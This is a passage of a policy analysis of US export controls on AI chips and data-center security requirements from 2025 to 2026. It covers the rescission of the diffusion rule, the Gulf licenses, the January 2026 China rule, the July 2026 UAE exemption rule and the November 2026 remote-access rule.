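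Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 to decide whether the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. On May 12, 2026, GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet a final action that Congress could review. But it found that the decision not to enforce the framework was final, applied to everyone and changed companies' rights and obligations, so Commerce should have submitted that decision to Congress.

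Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO accepted that agencies may set enforcement priorities or delay penalties, as in a year-long grace period for student loans during which borrowers still owed their payments and interest kept accruing. But Commerce was operating as though the framework no longer existed. GAO also cited Commerce's claim that the decision would have a "significant positive impact" on the market, which made it hard to present the policy as an internal matter.

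GAO's argument is persuasive, but it had little practical effect. GAO cannot order an agency to enforce a rule. If Commerce had submitted the policy, Congress could have passed a resolution to overturn it, but the president could have vetoed the resolution.

The remaining text created some legal risk for companies. Pillsbury points out that the government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act. A company that shipped chips to Brazil in June 2025 without the license that the text required could, in principle, be penalized in a case brought as late as June 2030. General Prohibition 10 could extend the risk to others who later handled the same chips. Such a case would be hard to justify, since the company could show that it had relied on the government's public promise, but a cautious bank or insurer might still have asked about the risk.

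It was also unclear which requirements BIS had stopped enforcing. In January 2025, it had put the worldwide license requirement in the same paragraph as the November 2023 requirement for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, so some exporters wondered whether both were suspended. BIS answered on May 31, 2026, more than a year after the announcement. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS had stopped enforcing only the destination-based requirements, and only for transactions that did not involve companies covered by the 2023 requirement. That requirement had remained "fully in force", according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

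The diffusion framework had replaced the 2023 list of destinations, which included the Gulf states, with a worldwide license requirement. BIS evidently continued to require licenses for the Gulf, since it otherwise would have had no reason to exempt two Emirati companies in July 2026. An exporter reading only the current regulations would have struggled to see why the government was enforcing the requirement for Abu Dhabi but not for Brazil.

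BIS could decline to punish a company that shipped without a license, but this did not make the company's customer a validated end user. A data center still needed BIS to grant it that status, and the published criteria were those of January 2025. Most data centers outside the Gulf no longer needed the status, however, because BIS had stopped enforcing the worldwide license requirement and the chip limits.

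### The formal rescission

BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it in mid-March, Chemical Facility Security News reports. The draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An administration official described the draft as preliminary. Withdrawing it left the diffusion framework in the regulations for another eight months.

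The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, as part of its interim final rule on remote access. It wrote that it had never enforced the diffusion rule and was formalizing what it had announced in May 2025. In its press release, BIS (2026) discussed only remote access, without mentioning the rescission, and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work.

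According to Gayed, BIS removed the worldwide license requirement, the license exception for companies from the 18 partner countries, and the small-order exception. It also removed the control on model weights and the related warning sign for cloud providers. Any future duty to protect weights will therefore need a different legal basis.

Morrison Foerster identifies two parts of the January 2025 rule that survived: a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the rule that brings foreign-made AI chips under US control. Neither sets any standard for how an operator runs a data center.

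### Whether a data center can still apply

Supplement No. 10, which contained the security requirements, remained in the regulations for more than a year after the May 2025 announcement. BIS's part of the electronic Code of Federal Regulations still listed it on July 17, 2026, and the Code still contained its National and Universal VEU terms in late August. The application instructions and committee procedures also remained in place that summer. Under the rules as written, a company could have applied throughout this period and would have had to meet the January 2025 guidelines. BIS does not appear to have said publicly whether it was accepting such applications.

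The legal status of the requirements since November 19 is less certain. Gayed writes that BIS removed the "Data Center VEU framework" from section 748.15, which suggests that the whole program has ended. But he also describes the change as the end of the program's "cap structure", which would mean that BIS removed only what it added in January 2025. His investment newsletter is weak evidence on this point because the answer depends on the amendment's exact wording.

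BIS's description of the rule fits the narrower change somewhat better. BIS says it is rescinding the regulations that implemented the diffusion rule, and data-center VEU status came from a separate rule three months earlier. However, the diffusion rule had rewritten section 748.15 to divide that status into two authorizations. Deleting both would leave no data-center authorization, so BIS would have had to restore the earlier text to bring back the October 2024 program.

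The rule's heading does not resolve this either. It lists part 748 among the parts BIS amended, but that part also contains the procedure for approving chip designers, and the November rule changed how manufacturers must treat designers' orders.

The possibilities for an applicant are quite different:

| Period | Data-center terms in the regulations | What an applicant had to show |
|---|---|---|
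| October 2024 to January 2025 | October 2024 program | Answers to the security questionnaire, judged case by case |
| January 2025 to November 2026 | January 2025 guidelines, unenforced from May 2025 | On paper, that it met or would meet the guidelines |
| Since November 19, 2026, if BIS restored the earlier text | October 2024 program | Answers to the questionnaire again |
| Since November 19, 2026, if BIS deleted the authorization | None | Nothing for VEU status; the supplier applies for an ordinary license |

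In either case, an applicant almost certainly no longer has to meet FedRAMP High or the Defense Department's building rules as a fixed condition of VEU status. If the October 2024 program is back, BIS can still include similar requirements in an individual approval letter. The program would also be useful in more places, because the November rule added Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that require a license for most companies without a US headquarters or parent.

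A developer planning a site in one of these countries should check the amended text of section 748.15 and ask BIS whether it is accepting applications before designing anything around VEU status. For now, it is safer to plan on an ordinary license, to which BIS can also attach security conditions.

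## Security conditions in later licenses, agreements and rules

BIS appears never to have approved a data center under the VEU program, but from 2025 it licensed large chip shipments to the Gulf under security terms it worked out with each company. Those terms probably resembled some of the January 2025 requirements, but the government has published so few of them that it is hard to tell how closely. In 2026 BIS also issued three public rules, one each on China, the UAE and remote access. These restored some checks on customers but left out nearly all the requirements for buildings, networks and staff.

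### Microsoft and G42 in 2024

The Gulf arrangements began before data-center VEU status existed. In April 2024 Microsoft announced it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, the Abu Dhabi technology group. US officials had been worried about G42's ties to Chinese companies, including Huawei, and took part in the negotiations. The two companies signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. It bound only the companies, which gave both governments assurances about how they would secure and use the technology. G42 also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations.

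This approach made an American company partly responsible for a foreign company's behavior. If G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could withhold services, and the US government could pressure Microsoft much more easily than it could pressure a firm in Abu Dhabi. BIS used similar reasoning in January 2025, when it let VEUs store advanced model weights in middle-group countries only if a company from the United States or a listed partner owned or operated the building. But Microsoft was also G42's investor and business partner, so it had commercial reasons not to enforce the promises strictly.

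Microsoft needed export licenses for its own data centers in the UAE as well. Microsoft says it was one of the few companies to get them from the Biden administration, largely because of its work to meet cybersecurity, national security and other technology conditions. Under these licenses it accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips in the country. If Microsoft measured equivalence by TPP, that is about 6,800 H100s.

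### The May 2025 agreements

On May 15, 2025, two days after the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the diffusion framework, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for technology cooperation. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), the agreement included the launch of a 1-gigawatt AI data center in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to those of the United States and to protect American technology from diversion. President Trump's visit to Saudi Arabia the same week led to commercial deals, several involving Humain, a new state-backed AI company.

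None of this authorized a shipment, because the 2023 license requirement still covered both countries and each supplier needed BIS's approval. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* reports that US officials had described a framework for sending hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to the two countries, but that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then held off on issuing licenses. A developer in Abu Dhabi therefore had a political promise about the number of chips but no published standard for designing its building.

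Microsoft received the first licenses of the new administration in September 2025. They let it ship Nvidia GB300 chips equivalent to another 60,400 A100s, a much older chip. By TPP, this is roughly 19,000 H100s or about 5,000 GB300s. Microsoft says the approvals were based on "updated and stringent technology safeguards". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Semafor that the company's work on cybersecurity and physical security would lay the groundwork for other large cloud companies to expand in the UAE.

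That prediction is reasonable if BIS reused the same conditions. But a competitor could not learn those conditions from Microsoft's license, because BIS must generally keep licensing information confidential.

### The approvals for G42 and Humain

In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approvals for G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. By CSIS's conversion, each approval equaled about 135,000 H100s, seven times what Microsoft had received in September. This was slightly more than the diffusion framework would have allowed a National VEU to have in one country, which was about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 and 120,000 in early 2026.

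G42 and Humain got far fewer chips than they had hoped for. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year and that Humain had advertised plans for 600,000 over three years. It calculates that 35,000 GB300s would fill a data center of about 100 megawatts, a tenth the size of the Abu Dhabi project's first stage.

The Commerce Department said the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and it did not say what these were. A few details have come out in other ways:

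- G42 planned to run the chips under its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, which the Commerce Department had approved, according to Oneindia's *UAE G42 Receives US Approval For Advanced AI Chips*.
- The licenses limited Chinese companies' remote access to data centers in the UAE, according to Just Security.
- G42's chief executive said the company would match everything it built in the UAE with equal construction in the United States.

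The last of these is an investment commitment and does nothing to secure a data center. Just Security also reports that the Commerce Department approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to carry out its investment pledges. BIS asked for nothing similar in January 2025, when all its conditions related in some way to security or competition with China.

The public still doesn't know whether either company had to meet FedRAMP High, what background checks its staff underwent, how much computing power it could rent to Chinese customers, or how often it had to report. Some secrecy is sensible, since details such as guard schedules would help a thief, but the January 2025 guidelines named a cybersecurity standard and a staff-vetting test without revealing such details. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (January 2026), which strongly favors more chip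 exports to the Gulf, recommended that the government publish the requirements as part of a clear roadmap.

Deliveries were slow. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025. By July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of undisclosed size, according to Just Security, which blames disputes within the US government for much of the delay.

After US and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones and missiles hit data centers in Bahrain and the UAE. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline in July, when Just Security published its analysis. Neither the VEU guidelines nor, as far as is publicly known, the licenses addressed this danger. The Defense Department standards for alarmed exits, which BIS adopted in 2025, do not protect against missiles. A government that wanted to protect chips and model weights in the Gulf would have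 to consider air defense, or how much to put there.

### How the UAE's conditions lapsed

BIS's rule of July 10, 2026 largely replaced the negotiated conditions in the UAE with a list of exempt recipients. Suppliers can send AI chips without a license to UAE government agencies, to G42 and its affiliate Core42, and to eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Shipments to anyone else in the country still need a license. BIS also said it would look favorably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

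The rule as published in the Federal Register sets no security standard for the listed companies' data centers. Just Security argues that because these companies no longer need licenses, they are also free of the conditions in their earlier licenses, including the limits on Chinese remote access. The October 2024 VEU program had the same weakness, since an operator's security commitments for a chip ended once that chip stopped needing a license. License conditions can protect model weights only while a license is required, and the government may drop that requirement for reasons unrelated to that protection, as it did here partly to reward a military partner.

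Morgan Lewis is less concerned about the effect. It notes that some UAE companies have already built compliance systems to meet US requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion, and expects these systems to shape what the government asks of other companies in the region. That seems plausible for new applicants, because BIS considers their compliance record. For G42, which is already on the list, the main incentive is the date its approval ends.

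G42 and Core42 lose their status on April 6, 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. According to the preamble, they will have to apply again if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then. BIS did not define that phrase, and the regulation itself includes only the expiry date. Becoming U.S. companies could give the US government more power over G42's management, but a change of ownership would not by itself add security measures such as drive encryption or technician vetting.

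The procedure is also looser than the one for VEUs, under which the End-User Review Committee needed the agreement of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments. Under the UAE rule, the commerce secretary decides after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security advisor. The Defense Department has no vote, though it might be expected to care most about Chinese military use of the chips.

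### Chips for China under published conditions

In January 2026 BIS published conditions for selling some AI chips to China. President Trump had announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 there in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government. According to JD Supra, the rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, a limit just high enough to include AMD's MI325X. It also limits memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. BIS reviews applications case by case, and only if the exporter shows that it has met a list of conditions.

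Suppose a Chinese cloud company wants 10,000 H200s. The process would go roughly as follows:

1. Nvidia certifies that the sale will not leave American customers short or take manufacturing capacity away from them. The computing power of the H200s it sends to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers. If it has sold 200,000 in the United States, it can send up to 100,000 to China.
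2. Nvidia shows that the buyer has adopted export compliance procedures, including customer screening, a condition that the Bureau of Industry and Security mentions in its announcement.
3. Nvidia gives BIS a list of the customers who will rent the chips remotely, if they or their ultimate parents are in China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, it must also verify the buyer's identity checks and physical security, along with restrictions on remote access and on transfers of model weights.
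4. An independent laboratory tests the chips in the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters there and no financial stake in any party to the sale.
5. BIS decides whether to grant the license.

The laboratory test confirms that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application. This guards against a seller mislabeling a more powerful product, but BIS learns nothing from the test about the data center that receives the chips.

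It also forces the chips to travel through the United States. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and shipping them directly from there to China would be a reexport or an export from abroad. BIS kept its presumption of denial for both, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). When the chips enter the United States, they are subject to a 25 percent import tariff that President Trump imposed at the same time. This lets the government collect its share without taxing exports, which the US Constitution forbids.

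The customer list is a stronger requirement than any BIS placed on Universal VEUs, and BIS receives it before the chips ship. But nearly every customer of a data center in China will be Chinese, so the list will mostly record ordinary business. BIS also has to rely on the exporter for facts about the buyer's conduct. Nvidia could not get all of Megaspeed's boxes opened in a friendly country, and checking how a cloud company in Shenzhen screens its tenants will be no easier. US officials can inspect goods in China only with the Chinese government's cooperation.

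Oddly, the rule for China states its security conditions more openly than the approvals for the Gulf. One explanation is that many members of Congress opposed the H200 sales, and published conditions helped the administration defend them. The January 2025 framework had excluded data centers in China altogether, so the new policy was weaker in the most important respect, whatever conditions came with it. BIS's under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

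Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that the US government had approved small quantities of chips for Chinese customers, but that the company had not yet earned any revenue from them. China's government also had reason to limit purchases because it wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

### The exports program and the draft worldwide rule

Alongside these restrictions, the administration set out to promote exports. Executive Order 14320 of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, which supports groups of companies that offer foreign customers a complete package of chips, data storage, models and applications. Each package must include measures to secure its AI models and systems, but the order set no standard for those measures.

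A package also has to comply with export controls, outbound investment rules and policies on end users. This adds little, because companies already had to obey the law. A package for a restricted destination still needs a license, and BIS can attach conditions to it. A consortium selling to a country with no license requirement could apparently choose its own security measures, subject to whatever the Commerce Department asked for when it selected proposals.

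The draft worldwide rule that BIS sent to the White House in February 2026 might have filled that gap. Press reports in early March described a system in which scrutiny rose with the size of the order. Small buyers would have faced a simple review, while the largest would have needed security promises from their governments and might have had to invest in American data centers. Like the diffusion framework, the reported system used size thresholds and government assurances. The investment condition was not part of that framework, but it resembled what the Commerce Department had already demanded of the UAE.

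BIS withdrew the draft in March without publishing it, so the public doesn't know which security standard, if any, it would have applied. On July 14, 2026, Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the diffusion rule and would work on new rules instead, according to Morgan Lewis. Four months later, BIS issued a rule on remote access, the closest thing to a successor so far.

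### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The November rule addresses ordinary Chinese companies that rent large numbers of chips abroad, a problem the January 2025 guidelines mostly did not address. BIS now requires a license to supply AI chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s.

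The new limit is low, at less than a quarter of the H100s a customer would need to run for a full year to reach the training threshold in paragraph 7 of the VEU guidelines. It also applies to any use of the chips except commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees. BIS suggested such a limit in October 2024 as a possible condition for individual data centers, without giving a number, and has now made it a general rule.

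Several details make the limit harder to avoid. BIS adds up the computing power of data centers that share resources and work as a unit. An operator that begins serving Chinese customers after its chips arrive may need a license for the change of use. An American chip stays subject to the rule when it is put into a foreign server, however small its share of the server's value.

The threshold apparently applies separately to each unconnected data center, so an operator with ten unconnected sites in different cities could rent Chinese companies a total of about 7,600 H100s' worth of computing power. That is enough for a good deal of AI work, but a customer would find it difficult to train one large model across the sites without fast links between them.

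Data centers that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". This penalty is similar to the main sanction in the VEU program, where an operator that broke the terms risked losing its future supply. It should work well on an operator that plans to buy each new generation of chips and less well on one that already has all the chips it needs.

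The rule also affects the UAE. BIS wrote in July that its list of approved companies does not override the controls in part 744 of the EAR, where it has now put the new limit. G42 should therefore again face a limit on its Chinese customers, four months after the one in its license stopped applying. Unlike the license limit, the new rule is violated only if a supplier knows about the customers.

BIS said in its press release that it aimed to align the protections on remote access with those on physical shipments. The rule sets no standards for cybersecurity, guards, staff or the storage of model weights. BIS also abolished the export control on weights, so that control no longer limits where an American company can store a closed model outside embargoed destinations.

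BIS added Malaysia and four other countries to its license requirement but excluded companies with a US headquarters or parent, provided the supplier reports the sale. A Malaysian operator therefore needs a license under this part of the rule, while an American competitor in Malaysia can be excluded. In January 2025, both would have had to meet the same security guidelines to fill a very large site. Nvidia responded to the added license requirement by stopping shipments to South-East Asia, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026).

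In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. He returned to the post a week after the article appeared. BIS had already been working on remote access, but the timing may help explain why it made the rule effective immediately and asked for comments afterwards.

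### Two bills in Congress

Congress has considered writing some of these protections into law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in both chambers in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a means of location verification and require exporters to tell BIS when they learn that chips have been diverted. BIS had only asked applicants for National VEU status how they could verify location, whereas the bill would make verification mandatory and apply it far beyond VEUs. Location verification would improve on the half-yearly chip accounts, which a dishonest operator could falsify, but it would not stop a Chinese tenant from using a chip that stays where it should be.

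The Remote Access Security Act would address that second problem by amending the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled goods directly. The House passed it by a large majority in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. Congress does not appear to have enacted either bill by early December.

The November rule makes the second bill less urgent but not redundant. BIS still regulates the supply of chips to the data center, and it controls the rental indirectly, through what the supplier or owner knows. Restrictions on future exports would have little effect on an operator whose building is full and who has no plans to expand. If the bill became law, BIS could require a license for the cloud service itself, and a court challenge to its authority would be much harder to win.

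### Negotiated terms or published rules

The best argument for negotiating is flexibility. BIS's published guidelines applied FedRAMP High to sites with no secret models to protect and cited an alarm standard that many foreign companies could not obtain. An official negotiating with G42 could accept an equivalent alarm. The government can also ask for more where the risk is greater, as it presumably did in the UAE because of G42's history with Huawei. Negotiation also put chips in data centers, whereas the VEU program produced no known approvals. That comparison is a little unfair because neither version of the program lasted more than a few months before the government changed course.

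Negotiation was also slow. Six months passed between the Gulf agreements and the approvals for G42 and Humain, and G42 was still waiting for most of its chips the following summer. A company can start meeting published requirements before applying, but without them it has to wait for officials to tell it what they want, and the officials may then change their minds.

The more serious problem with secrecy is that outsiders cannot tell whether the conditions are any good. "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" could describe something stricter than the January 2025 guidelines or a few pages of promises. Researchers found gaps and drafting errors in the guidelines because they could read them. Just Security also notes that the November 2025 approvals came after the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of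 President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The order of events does not show that the investment influenced the approvals. If the government had published its security terms, people could have judged the approvals on their merits.

Neither method has a good record on equal treatment. The diffusion framework treated Poland worse than Germany, and the July 2026 rule names the companies it favors, even though both were public. A general rule does give competitors a standard they can try to meet. A Saudi company could have applied for National VEU status on the same terms as an Emirati one, while under the 2026 arrangements G42 needs no license and Humain does. Just Security doubts that favoring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel can last, and there are signs that it won't. On December 1, The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined*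 (2026) reported plans for another large expansion, with more than 200,000 Nvidia chips to go into use in Israel by 2030. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule, which contains no security standard for approved companies, to be the template for such countries.

A combination would probably work better than either method alone. BIS could publish a minimum standard for any site above a certain size, accept local equivalents, and negotiate extra conditions where the country or company is risky. It could publish the subjects that the conditions cover but keep each site's sensitive details confidential. It would also need to separate the security conditions from the license requirement, so that the conditions did not disappear when a country's diplomatic standing improved. The National VEU guidelines were the beginnings of such a system, since they combined common requirements with the freedom to add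 more.

The table compares the January 2025 requirements with later licenses, agreements and rules. "Unpublished" means that officials or companies have said security terms exist but have not given enough detail for a comparison, and "absent" means that the published terms set no comparable requirement. The row on barred uses reads "weakened" for the later rules because the existing controls in part 744 generally depend on what a company knows and are narrower than paragraph 9 on human rights.

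| January 2025 requirement (paragraph) | Gulf licenses, 2025 | American AI Exports Program | China rule, January 2026 | UAE rule for listed companies, July 2026 | Remote-access rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure buildings and networks (14) | Unpublished | Weakened | Weakened | Absent | Absent |
| Staff vetting (18) | Unpublished | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Protection of model weights (8, 15) | Unpublished | Weakened | Weakened | Absent | Absent |
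| Limits on suppliers and owners (3, 13) | Unpublished | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Ban on military and other harmful uses (9) | Unpublished | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened |
| Customer checks and lists (11 and reporting rules) | Unpublished | Absent | Kept | Absent | Weakened |
| Limits on ordinary Chinese companies' remote use (7) | Unpublished | Absent | Weakened | Absent | Strengthened |
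| Permission to train the largest models for other foreign customers (7) | Unpublished | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Chip accounts and inspections (10, 11) | Unpublished | Absent | Absent | Absent | Weakened |
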